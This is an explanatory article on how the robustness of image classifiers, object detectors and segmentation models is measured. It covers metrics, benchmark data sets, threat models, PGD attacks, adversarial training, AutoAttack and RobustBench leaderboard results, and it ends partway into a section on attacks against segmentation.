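# Robustness tests on small image benchmarks and what they show about object detection and segmentation

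## Three vision tasks and how their robustness is tested

In computer vision, a model is robust if it keeps giving correct answers when the image changes in ways that shouldn't matter. The change may come from fog, camera shake or image compression, or from an attacker who has worked out which pixels to alter. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a large benchmark of segmentation and detection models, points out that researchers have studied robustness mostly in image classifiers, which give a whole image one label. Cars, robots and medical systems depend on models that do harder tasks. Object detectors draw a box around each object they find, and semantic segmentation models assign a class to every pixel.

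Suppose a paper reports that a defence keeps a classifier accurate under attack on 32-by-32-pixel images. An engineer who maintains a car's pedestrian detector can't tell from this result whether the defence would help her. Her detector works on full street photographs with several people, some far away, and it has to locate each person as well as recognise that it is a person. Its score comes from a different formula, and an attacker has more ways to lower it. The defence may still be useful, but to judge that she needs to know what each kind of model produces, how researchers score it, and what they allow an attacker to do.

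### Inputs, outputs and the parts of a model

All three kinds of model take in a grid of pixels, each with three brightness values (red, green and blue), usually from 0 to 255. They differ in their output. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes classification as naming what is in the picture, and detection as giving the position and extent of every instance of every target class. A classifier's test picture has one official label even if it shows more than one thing. In the paper's example, a picture labelled "strawberry" also contains an apple. A detector returns a list of boxes of any length, each box with a class and a confidence score. A semantic segmentation model returns a map the same size as the picture, with a class at each position. It doesn't separate individual objects, so two pedestrians standing side by side with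 no gap between them come out as one region of "person".

The number of answers per picture therefore differs greatly between tasks. Pictures in MS-COCO, a standard detection data set, contain 7.7 objects on average, according to *Explaining What Machines See* (2025). A segmentation model gives 65,536 answers for a picture of 256 by 256 pixels.

Models for the three tasks are built more alike than their outputs suggest. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023) divides a detector into a backbone, which turns the picture into features such as edges, textures and parts, and detection-specific modules. The most important of these modules here is the head, which turns features into boxes and classes. Segmentation models have the same structure, but their head produces a pixel map. Developers usually train the backbone first as a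 classifier on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, then attach the head and train the whole model further on the smaller detection set. A classifier's robustness might therefore carry over to the engineer's detector through the backbone. She could start from one that somebody has already made robust, and public collections such as RobustBench offer many.

### Accuracy, overlap and average precision

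The usual score for a classifier is accuracy, the share of test pictures it labels correctly. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered pictures, and robust accuracy is accuracy under the strongest attack tried.

Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels that a segmentation model labels correctly, and it can be high even when the model misses a whole class. If a street scene has 990 pixels of road and 10 of pedestrian, a model that labels everything "road" has a pixel accuracy of 99%. Intersection over union (IoU) is calculated separately for each class, by dividing the number of pixels in both the prediction and the ground truth by the number in either. In this example, IoU is 990/1,000 = 0.99 for road and 0/10 = 0 for pedestrian, so the mean over classes (mIoU) is 0.495. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* reports both pixel accuracy and mIoU and finds that they correlate strongly across models. When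 there are many classes, however, mIoU can still be high if a model misses one rare class.

A detected box normally counts as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a 10 by 10 pixel object inside a predicted box of 20 by 20. The box contains the whole object, but the overlap is 100 pixels and the union is 400, so the IoU is only 0.25 and the detection fails. The error is about 5 pixels in each dimension, which is also the average error of a human annotator, so the ImageNet contest loosened its threshold for very small objects. Shifting a box also lowers the IoU more for small objects than for large ones. If a predicted box has the right size but is shifted sideways by s pixels from an object w pixels wide, the IoU is (w − s)/(w + s), which is at least 0.5 only when s is at most a third of w. A shift of 4 pixels therefore makes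 the detection fail for a pedestrian 10 pixels wide but makes little difference for one 90 pixels wide.

Average precision (AP) then scores the whole list of boxes for one class. The scorer sorts the boxes by confidence and, going down the list, matches each to a true object not already matched to an earlier box, so a second box on the same pedestrian counts as a false detection. At each point in the list, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects found. AP averages precision over the levels of recall.

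Suppose the test set contains two pedestrians and the detector returns three boxes: one with confidence 0.9 on a pedestrian, one with 0.8 on a lamp post, and one with 0.6 on the other pedestrian. Precision is 1/1 when the detector finds the first pedestrian and 2/3 when it finds the second, so AP is (1 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.83. If an attacker shifts the last box sideways until its IoU falls below 0.5, AP drops to 0.5 even though every class label stays the same. An image classifier can't fail this way because it doesn't predict boxes.

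AP50 is AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, the convention of the PASCAL VOC contest. *Comparative analysis of deep learning image detection algorithms* lists the main COCO score as the average of AP over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. A detector that finds every object with an IoU of exactly 0.62 and draws no false boxes has an AP50 of 100% but a COCO score of 30%, because its boxes pass only three of the ten thresholds. Papers often write mAP for the mean AP over classes.

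### The data sets

| Data set | What the labels mark | Picture size in pixels | Classes | Test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | one label per picture | 32 × 32 | 10 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | one label per picture | 32 × 32 | 100 | 10,000 |
| SVHN | one digit per crop | 32 × 32 | 10 | 26,032 |
| ImageNet (2012) | one label per picture | 256 × 256 after resizing | 1,000 | 100,000 (labels withheld) |
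| PASCAL VOC 2007 | boxes | varies | 20 | 4,952 |
| MS-COCO | boxes and object outlines | varies | 80 | over 80,000 |

Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes both CIFAR sets, which show animals, vehicles and household objects. ImageNet's organisers keep the test labels private, so researchers test on its 50,000 validation pictures instead, as *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) does. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016) gives the picture size as 256 by 256. *Microsoft COCO*, by Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), lists 91 object types, of which the COCO detection contest uses 80. *A Survey on Instance Segmentation* (2020) counts 40,504 validation pictures in COCO, in addition to the test pictures. Segmentation is often tested on other datasets, such as those used in *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*: ADE20K, which contains varied scenes;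 Cityscapes, which contains city streets; and a later edition of PASCAL VOC.

Netzer, Wang and colleagues built SVHN from Google Street View photographs in *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*. They had in mind a system in which a detector would find the house number in the street scene and a recogniser would then read each digit. The 32-by-32 version contains digits that people and software had already located and cropped, so it can test the robustness of digit recognition but not of detection.

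The difference in scale also matters. A whole CIFAR image covers 1,024 pixels, and COCO classes any object with a smaller area as "small".

### What an attacker may do

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. A claim of robustness to such inputs means little without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. In most of the literature, the attacker may add a perturbation δ to the image x if the size of δ stays within a budget ε.

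Two measures of the size of a change to an image are common. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single brightness value. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the attacker may change every value by up to 8 steps on the 0–255 scale. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an ℓ2 budget allows a few large changes or many small ones.

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms scale differently with picture size. A CIFAR picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and if each moves by the full 8/255, the ℓ2 norm of the change is about 1.74. A 256 × 256 picture has 196,608 values, so the same ℓ∞ budget allows an ℓ2 norm of about 13.9, eight times as much. If the ℓ2 budget stays at 1.74 and is spread evenly over the larger picture, each value can move by only 1/255. A researcher who copies ε from a CIFAR paper into a detection experiment is therefore also choosing how strong the attacker is, perhaps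 without noticing.

An attack's success depends on what the attacker knows about the model as well as on the perturbation budget. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, while a black-box attacker does not and may have to craft the perturbation on a substitute model. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) measured the difference on a defended CIFAR-10 classifier, using an ℓ∞ budget of 8 steps in pixel value. The classifier's accuracy was 87.3% on clean images. A seven-iteration attack reduced it to 50.0% when computed on the classifier itself, 64.2% when computed on an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when computed on a copy with ordinary training. The last result alone would make the classifier look almost invulnerable. Evaluators now expect adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with full knowledge of the defence.

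### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The attack in that experiment was projected gradient descent (PGD), still the usual starting point. It relies on the loss L, the number that training pushes down and that is large when the model's answer is wrong. The attacker pushes it up. For every brightness value in the picture, the gradient of L shows whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and PGD takes repeated steps in the raising direction:

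xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y) ) )

Here xₜ is the picture after t steps, θ the model's weights, y the true label and α the step size. The projection Π moves any value outside the budget back to the budget's edge.

For example, if a pixel value is originally 120, and ε = 8 and α = 2, the settings that Mądry and colleagues used for training, the value may lie anywhere from 112 to 128. PGD usually starts at a random point in that range, say 125. Only the sign of the gradient matters, so a gradient of +0.003 moves the value up by the full step of 2, to 127. If the next gradient is also positive, the step takes the value to 129, and the projection brings it back to 128. The other 3,071 values of the picture move at the same time, each up or down according to its own gradient.

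The number and size of an attack's steps can decide the result. The classifier above kept 56.1% accuracy after a single step of size ε (the fast gradient sign method, FGSM) and 45.8% after twenty steps of PGD. The difference was far larger when Li and colleagues re-tested AARD, a defence for detectors that includes a network meant to tell attacked pictures from clean ones. Its developers had claimed an AP50 of 41.5% under an attack on the detector's class predictions. Earlier tests of this kind had set the step size equal to ε, so a pixel value that starts at 120 could only ever be 112, 120 or 128. Li and colleagues kept the released code, the released weights and the budget, but cut the step to a quarter of ε, following the practice behind AutoAttack, a standard package of attacks on classifiers. AP50 fell to 0.7%, below the 1.3% of a detector with no defence. They found that the added network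 reacted only to large perturbations and missed attacks made of many small steps.

Adversarial training is the main defence that has held up. In place of the loss on clean pictures, the developer minimises the loss on the worst picture within the budget:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over training pictures and their labels. The inner maximum is an attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. In practice, the developer runs PGD on each batch of pictures and then updates the weights using the attacked pictures. With seven attack steps, this takes about eight times as many passes through the network as normal training.

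If one could solve the inner problem exactly, a small loss would guarantee that no allowed perturbation does much harm. PGD only approximates the solution, so it might miss a worse perturbation. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single test pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured from this that attacks which use only gradients will not do much better. The clustering is good evidence for the small classifiers they examined, but it isn't a proof, and it doesn't cover detectors. The defence also lowers accuracy on clean pictures. On CIFAR-10, a network of the same design reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with the defence.

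The same formula applies to detection, with only the loss L changed. Li and colleagues write the detection loss as the sum of a term for the boxes' classes and a term for their positions, and an attacker may maximise either or both. For segmentation, L includes a term for every pixel. The engineer can therefore adversarially train her detector in the same way, but "the worst picture within the budget" now depends on the goal she assumes the attacker has.

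### Adversarial perturbations and common corruptions

A common corruption is a change that nobody has aimed at the model: noise, blur, snow, fog, JPEG compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the standard test for classifiers by applying 15 such corruptions to ImageNet pictures, each at five severities. They also put the difference from adversarial robustness into formulas. With f for the classifier, P for probability over test pictures and C for the set of corruptions, corruption robustness is an average,

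E over c in C of P( f(c(x)) = y ),

and adversarial robustness is a minimum,

min over ‖δ‖ < b of P( f(x + δ) = y ),

where b is a small budget. Read literally, the second formula picks one δ for all pictures. Attacks such as PGD choose a new δ for each picture, which is harder on the model.

A simple linear model shows how far apart an average and a minimum can be. Suppose the model adds up the 3,072 values of a CIFAR picture, each multiplied by a weight of size w that may be positive or negative. An attacker who moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight shifts the total by 3,072 · ε · w. Noise that moves every value by ε in a random direction mostly cancels out, and its typical effect is √3,072 · ε · w, or about 55 · ε · w. The attack therefore has about 55 times the effect of the noise, although both change every value by the same amount. For a picture of 256 by 256 pixels,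 the factor is about 443. Deep networks aren't linear, but their loss is often close to linear within a small budget, which is why even a one-step attack works as well as it does. A model can therefore withstand noise and still be vulnerable to an attack, and *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites earlier work that proved this.

Robustness to attacks doesn't guarantee robustness to corruptions either. A change in daylight that brightens every pixel by 40 steps lies far outside a budget of 8, so adversarial training within that budget may not protect against it. In practice there is some overlap. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defence that attackers had already bypassed, still made a classifier's predictions considerably steadier under common perturbations. For segmentation, *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*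 compared models on attacks and on corruptions and found a positive but not strong correlation, and only for attacks with an ℓ2 budget. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, nearly all the models failed completely, so there were too few differences between them to measure a correlation.

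## What robustness scores on CIFAR, SVHN and ImageNet measure

A robust accuracy score is only as reliable as the strongest attack used to measure it. For years, research teams attacked their own defences with settings they chose themselves, so the same percentage could mean different things in two papers. By 2020 there were over 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and it was often unclear which defences made models more robust and which only made the usual attacks fail. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard that applies the same test to every classifier.

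Some published defences turned out to give almost no protection. As of 2 April 2026, the CIFAR-10 page of RobustBench lists four from 2019 and 2020 that score 89% to 94% on clean pictures and between 0% and 1.35% under attack. A network with no defence scores 0% under attack. Two of the four appeared at leading conferences.

Another defence on the page, k-winners-take-all, shows how this can happen. It keeps only the k largest activations in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture can alter which activations are kept, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the output a short step away. Its developers reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. Croce and colleagues measured 18.5% with their standard test, then 7.4% after giving one of the attacks 30 random starts instead of one. The adversarial pictures existed, but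 the gradients didn't lead to them, a problem researchers call gradient masking.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

The standard test is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in a fixed order and leaves the user no settings to tune.

It starts with a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, which guards against the mistake that made the AARD detector look robust. This attack maximises cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true label.

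A defence can make the gradient of the cross-entropy useless to an attacker, even by accident. Suppose a classifier gives the true class a raw score (logit) of 3, the runner-up 1 and a third class 0. The cross-entropy is about 0.17, and its gradient gives the attacker a useful direction. If all the logits are multiplied by 100, their order stays the same, so the classifier makes the same predictions and is no more robust. But the probability of the runner-up drops to about e⁻²⁰⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient then becomes zero too, so PGD stays where it is.

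AutoAttack therefore runs the same kind of PGD again with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = − ( z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Here z_y is the logit of the true class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. In the example, the loss is −2/3 before the multiplication and −200/300 after it, so the scale of the logits does not affect the loss. The loss becomes positive once a wrong class has the largest logit.

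The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that gives the picture a wrong label, targeting one wrong class at a time, and succeeds if that change fits within the budget. The last, Square Attack, alters square regions of the picture at random and keeps the alterations that bring the classifier closer to an error. It uses only the output scores, not gradients, so a defence that hides its gradients has no special protection against it.

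Each attack receives only the pictures on which all the earlier ones failed, and a picture counts towards robust accuracy only if the classifier labels the clean version correctly and every attack fails. A demonstration in the project's documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* page, runs the two PGD attacks on 50 CIFAR-10 pictures. The classifier labelled 46 correctly before any attack. The cross-entropy attack broke 19 of these and the DLR attack broke one more, which left 26, or 52%. An ordinary PGD attack had left 58%. On the full test set, with all four attacks, the same classifier keeps 59.53%. The gap between 52% and 59.53% is unsurprising, because a sample of 50 pictures has a standard error of about 7 points.

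AutoAttack combines the results of its attacks picture by picture. Averaging them would overstate robustness. If one attack succeeds on the first two of five pictures and another succeeds on the next two, each alone leaves an accuracy of 60%, and so does their average. But an attacker who can try both succeeds on four of the five, so the robust accuracy is 20%. Croce and colleagues repeat a criticism of DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark, for reporting such averages.

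Even the combined score is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a fifth attack might break more pictures. Calculating the exact value is infeasible for networks of useful size. How much AutoAttack overestimates robust accuracy depends on the model. For one small network on the CIFAR-10 page, a mathematical proof guarantees robustness on 32.24% of the test pictures and AutoAttack fails on 32.64%, so the overestimate is at most 0.4 points. For k-winners-take-all, AutoAttack's score was at least 11 points too high.

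### What RobustBench admits

Croce and colleagues restricted the leaderboard to the kinds of model they thought a fixed test could evaluate reliably. A classifier must have non-zero gradients with respect to the input image. A model that first rounds every brightness value to one of a few levels fails this condition, because a very small change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value. Gradient attacks then have no gradient to follow, and attacks that work without gradients are weaker. Croce and colleagues knew of no competitive defence that relied on zero gradients alone.

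The classifier must also give the same output each time it sees the same picture. Random steps make the gradients noisy, and the usual fix, averaging over many runs, doesn't always work. A random model may also classify the same attacked picture correctly on one run and wrongly on another, so its robust accuracy needs a different definition.

Finally, the rules exclude models that solve an optimisation problem while classifying, for example by first searching for a cleaned-up version of each picture. An attacker would have to calculate gradients through the whole search, which takes a huge amount of computation or is impossible. Each of these defences needs its own attack, and no standard test exists for them. The rules may therefore exclude some good defences, a bias that Croce and colleagues accepted to get reliable scores. The rules also require a public paper and a copy of the trained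 model.

AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. An attack that uses less information about the model shouldn't do better, so a drop this large suggests that the gradients are misleading. The leaderboard also lists the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found by any method.

MeanSparse, a method from 2024, shows why that column is necessary. It adds an operation to an adversarially trained network that flattens small variations of each feature around the feature's average, so that small perturbations don't get through. Gradient attacks also rely on these small variations to find effective perturbations. On CIFAR-10, MeanSparse appeared to raise the best network's score from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an attack that replaces the flattening with a smooth substitute when calculating gradients brought it down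 to 73.10%. The same happened to a second CIFAR-10 network (71.07% without MeanSparse, 72.08% with it, 68.94% after the stronger attack) and to a third network on the CIFAR-100 page of RobustBench (42.66%, 44.78% and 42.25%). The whole improvement disappeared each time. The leaderboard shows no warning for any of the three, probably because the warning is based only on comparisons between AutoAttack's own attacks.

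### The best scores

| Data set and ℓ∞ budget | Best network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% (AutoAttack only) |

The CIFAR rows come from RobustBench's pages as of 2 and 3 April 2026. The ImageNet row comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of the models on RobustBench, and gives the score under AutoAttack rather than the lowest known score. A stronger attack lowered MeanSparse's scores by two to three points in all three CIFAR cases, so its ImageNet score of 62.12% may also be too high.

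These results all predate 2026. According to Bunzel, the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, and Ecosyste.ms recorded in August 2025 that nobody had changed the project's code since March. The ranking also omits at least one stronger result. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet, almost nine points above the entry in the table, for a network with a billion parameters trained on a billion images.

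CIFAR-100 is much harder than CIFAR-10 at the same budget. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) has a WideResNet-70-16 on both leaderboards, each trained with 50 million additional pictures. Of the pictures that the model labels correctly, 76% stay correct under attack on CIFAR-10 and 57% on CIFAR-100. With 100 classes, each picture is close to more wrong labels, and each class has a tenth as many real training pictures.

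### Synthetic pictures and larger networks

Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training method first set the standard on CIFAR-10 with a network that scores 44.04% on today's test. Most entries near the top of the leaderboard still use adversarial training. The gain of nearly 30 points since then came largely from more training pictures and larger networks, and the leaderboard has enough matched entries to separate the two effects. In the table below, the numbers in a network's name give its depth and width, so a WideResNet-70-16 has 70 layers, each 16 times as wide as in the basic design. The synthetic pictures come from generative models.

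| Network | No added pictures (2020) | 1 million synthetic (2021) | 100 million synthetic (2021) | Newer generator (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | – | 56.66% | 58.50% | – |
| WideResNet-28-10 | – | 60.73% | 63.38% | 67.31% (20 million) |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 57.14% | 64.20% | 66.10% | 70.69% (50 million) |

In each of the two middle columns, the largest network scores about 7.5 points higher than the smallest. Within rows, increasing the number of synthetic images from 1 million to 100 million adds two or three points. Switching to the newer generator adds about four more with fewer images, so image quality seems to matter more than quantity. The columns come from four papers with different training recipes, so the differences between columns can't be due to the data alone.

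Bartoldson and colleagues hold first place with a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). It was trained on 300 million synthetic pictures, or 6,000 for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 real training pictures. The leaderboard still lists the network as using no extra data, but mentions the synthetic pictures in a note. A second network from the paper, a WideResNet-82-8 trained on the same number of synthetic pictures, is in third place with a robust accuracy of 71.59%. The first-place network scores 2.1 points higher. It is twice as wide and slightly deeper, which by a rough count gives it 4.6 times as many weights.

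100% may not be the right upper limit for this score. RobustBench takes its limits on how much an image can be changed from earlier papers, which chose them so that no permitted change should alter the true label. But CIFAR images are so coarse that some are hard to recognise even unaltered. If a change of 8/255 makes some of them ambiguous even to people, part of the 26% shortfall is not a failure of the network.

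### What changes on ImageNet

The best designs differ between small and large pictures. The ten highest entries for CIFAR-10 all contain a WideResNet, a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors across the whole picture. The highest transformer, a design that splits the picture into patches and learns which of them to combine, ranks 44th with 57.58%. On ImageNet, a transformer, Swin-L, ranks first. A common explanation is that transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about pictures and so need more examples to learn from. But the CIFAR-10 ranking doesn't isolate the effect of design, because its highest transformer dates from 2022, before the best synthetic data was available.

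Money also matters more on ImageNet, because training takes far more computation. The training set has about 1.28 million pictures, 26 times as many as CIFAR-10, and at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels, each has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture. One pass through the set therefore covers about 1,250 times as many values, and adversarial training multiplies that work several times. This may be why 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet models in Bunzel's study use no extra data, while about a quarter of the CIFAR-10 models use some. Wang's result with a billion pictures suggests that more data would also help on ImageNet, if developers can afford to train on it.

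The scores can't be compared directly because the two budgets differ. Swin-L keeps 79% of its correct answers under attack, the same share as the best CIFAR-10 network, but the attack on Swin-L may change each value in the picture only half as much. Other branches of the field use other budgets. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, review black-box attacks that rely on a substitute model, and they test ImageNet pictures at 16/255, four times RobustBench's budget. The larger budget partly makes up for what such attackers don't know about the target model. Percentages from that literature therefore can't be compared with RobustBench's.

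None of these rankings include SVHN. RobustBench has leaderboards for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and VanillaBench follows its choice of datasets. Croce and colleagues used SVHN to test whether CIFAR-10 classifiers become less confident on unfamiliar kinds of images, in this case house numbers. Classifiers with ℓ∞ adversarial training did worse on this test than ordinary ones.

Adding SVHN to CIFAR makes a robustness test slightly broader, and is most useful for catching methods that researchers have tuned too closely to CIFAR. Digits differ only in shape, whereas colour and background help to tell a ship from a deer. Some standard tricks also stop working on SVHN. For example, CIFAR training usually includes mirrored copies of the pictures, which doesn't suit digits because a mirrored 2 is no longer a 2.

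### Does a larger picture make the attack easier?

An ℓ∞ budget of ε limits how far each value in a picture can move, but not how many values can change, so the largest ℓ2 change it permits in a picture with n values is ε√n. For a CIFAR picture at 8/255, this is the 1.74 calculated earlier. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the limit at 4/255 is 6.09. A Cityscapes street photograph of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels has about 6.3 million values, so the limit at 4/255 is 39.3. That is more than 22 times the CIFAR figure, even though each value can move only half as far.

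The street photograph's own ℓ2 norm also grows with √n, so the photograph is not 22 times harder to defend. If every value is at the middle of the brightness range, the norm of the largest permitted change is 6.3% of the image's norm at 8/255 and 3.1% at 4/255, whatever the image's size.

Extra pixels alone need not help the attacker. If each pixel of a 32-by-32 CIFAR picture is replaced with a 7-by-7 block of identical pixels, the picture becomes 224 by 224 and the attacker has 49 times as many values to change. But a model can average each block and pass the resulting 32-by-32 picture to an ordinary CIFAR classifier. If no value changes by more than ε, no average does either, so the model is exactly as robust as that classifier is on the original pictures. If the limit is instead a fixed ℓ2 norm for the whole change, the attacker is seven times weaker, because averaging divides the norm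 of any change by at least seven.

Real networks don't simply average, because people use large pictures for their fine detail. In the linear model of the previous section, the attacker's effect was n · ε · w, where w is the size of the weights. As pictures grow, this effect stays the same if the weights shrink in proportion to 1/n, but grows with √n if they shrink only as 1/√n. The effect on a trained detector or segmentation model could follow either pattern or a different one, so researchers have to measure it.

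The calculation is more useful for comparing budgets on images of the same size. RobustBench's ℓ2 leaderboard for CIFAR-10 uses a budget of 0.5, less than a third of the 1.74 possible under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. This helps explain why the top ℓ2 entry in Bunzel's study has a robust accuracy as high as 87.28%. But the ℓ2 budget also allows some changes that the ℓ∞ budget doesn't, such as moving a single value by half the brightness range.

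### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

Mądry and colleagues reported their network's clean accuracy after ordinary training and after adversarial training. Most later papers leave out the ordinary network. Bunzel calculated the missing difference for all 186 robust models in four RobustBench rankings by subtracting an ordinary model's accuracy from each robust model's clean accuracy. The result depends heavily on the choice of ordinary model, so the study uses several: the best in the published rankings, the median, the best as of the year the robust model appeared, and one with the same architecture.

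| Ranking | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to same architecture (exact matches only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | −12.01 points | −7.92 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | −7.71 points | −4.04 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | −29.47 points | −13.96 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | −17.88 points | −8.52 points |

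The exact matches better show how much accuracy a model loses through adversarial training itself. Bunzel also gives figures that include approximate matches, which were necessary for about half the models because nobody had published an ordinary accuracy for their architecture. For CIFAR-100, these figures seem to contain an error. A WideResNet-70-16 with a clean accuracy of 75.13% is listed as 20.21 points below its ordinary counterpart, which would make the counterpart 95.34% accurate, exactly the value Bunzel uses for the same architecture on CIFAR-10. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 reaches 80.75% on CIFAR-100, so the true gap for this model is probably nearer 6 points than 20. The exact matches for CIFAR-100 don't have this problem, but there are only ten of them.

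These averages include many old models, and newer robust models lose less clean accuracy. On ImageNet, the mean clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024. The size of the loss also depends on which ordinary model is used for comparison. The best robust CIFAR-10 network, with 93.68% clean accuracy, is 5.8 points below the best ordinary model in Bunzel's study but only 1.1 points below the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 that RobustBench lists for reference.

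Which gap is relevant depends on the purpose of the comparison. The larger gap is relevant to an engineer choosing a model for a product, because her alternative to a robust model is the best ordinary model available. A researcher studying what adversarial training does to a network needs to hold everything else fixed, and even the same-architecture comparisons don't do this. The best robust network was trained on 300 million synthetic images, while the ordinary networks it is compared with were trained without them. With those images, the ordinary networks would probably score higher, which would widen the measured gap.

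Some of the loss in clean accuracy is avoidable. MixedNUTS, an entry on both CIFAR leaderboards, combines a robust network with a more accurate one. On CIFAR-100 it has a clean accuracy of 83.08%, almost 8 points higher than the leader's, and a robust accuracy of 41.80%, 0.9 points lower. It ranks third by robust accuracy alone.

### The case for small benchmarks, and its limits

Small images let researchers test many ideas repeatedly. Mistakes in an evaluation are easy to find when other researchers can download the model and attack it themselves, as they did with MeanSparse. Researchers have now run the same four attacks on nearly a hundred defended CIFAR-10 classifiers, and nothing comparable exists for detectors. The ranking also doesn't seem to be just luck with one set of test images. Croce and colleagues tested the classifiers on a newly collected CIFAR-10 test set and on similar images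 from another source, and the models with higher robust accuracy on the original set tended to have higher robust accuracy on the others.

The top-ranked networks have partly lost the savings that come from using small pictures. The leading CIFAR-10 network uses 300 million synthetic pictures, which together contain almost five times as many brightness values as the whole ImageNet training set. A method that needs so much data on 32-by-32 pictures may be impractical for street photographs, because nobody has a comparable supply with a correct label for every pixel.

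A single robust accuracy figure also leaves out a good deal about a classifier. Croce and colleagues found that robustness varied widely between classes and was especially low for "deer" under ℓ∞ attacks. Most of the classifiers with ℓ∞ adversarial training were also underconfident, giving probabilities that were too low for how often they were right. In a detector, a uniform drop in confidence wouldn't change average precision, which depends only on the order of the scores, but it could stop a car from braking if it brakes only for pedestrians detected with a confidence above 0.5. Robust accuracy also doesn't measure performance on corrupted images. Adversarial training helps on average across corruptions, but in an example from the RobustBench documentation, three adversarially trained classifiers had between 22.0% and 38.8% accuracy in heavy fog, while an ordinary one had 74.4%. Croce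 and colleagues warn that a good score doesn't make a model safe to deploy.

They also expected the structure of their benchmark to suit other tasks, including segmentation. AutoAttack's central rule, which drops a picture from the test as soon as one attack produces a wrong label, doesn't carry over unchanged. The rule suits classifiers because a wrong label can't get any more wrong. An attack that makes 30,000 of the 65,536 labels in a segmentation map wrong could still do more damage. A second attack might mislabel fewer pixels in total but erase the only pedestrian.

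## Attacks on semantic segmentation

An attack on a segmentation model has to change the label of every pixel with one small perturbation, whereas an attack on a classifier has to change only one label. An image of 473 by 473 pixels, a common size in tests on PASCAL VOC, has 223,729 labels. Neighbouring labels depend on overlapping parts of the image, so a step that makes some pixels wrong can make others right again. A weak attack can therefore leave many pixels correctly labelled and make the model look robust.

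Early tests of robust segmentation models used PGD with settings similar to those for classifiers. In *SegPGD*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) showed how much the number of steps matters. They adversarially trained PSPNet, a widely used segmentation model, on Cityscapes street scenes and attacked it with PGD at 8/255. The model's mIoU was 28.8% after 10 steps, 17.3% after 20, 9.3% after 40 and 4.0% after 100, so stopping at 10 steps would have given a score about seven times too high.

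### Why cross-entropy is a poor objective

The attack needs so many steps partly because of its loss. On a segmentation model, PGD normally maximises the sum of the cross-entropy losses of all pixels. By the chain rule, the gradient of such a sum is

∇ₓ Σₐ L(uₐ, yₐ) = Σₐ Σₖ (∂L/∂uₐₖ) · ∇ₓ uₐₖ

where a runs over the pixels, k runs over the classes, and uₐₖ is the logit of class k at pixel a. The last factor depends on the network. The factor before it depends on the loss, and it determines how strongly each pixel pulls on the perturbation. For cross-entropy it is p − 1 for the true class and p for every other class, where p is the probability that the model gives to the class.

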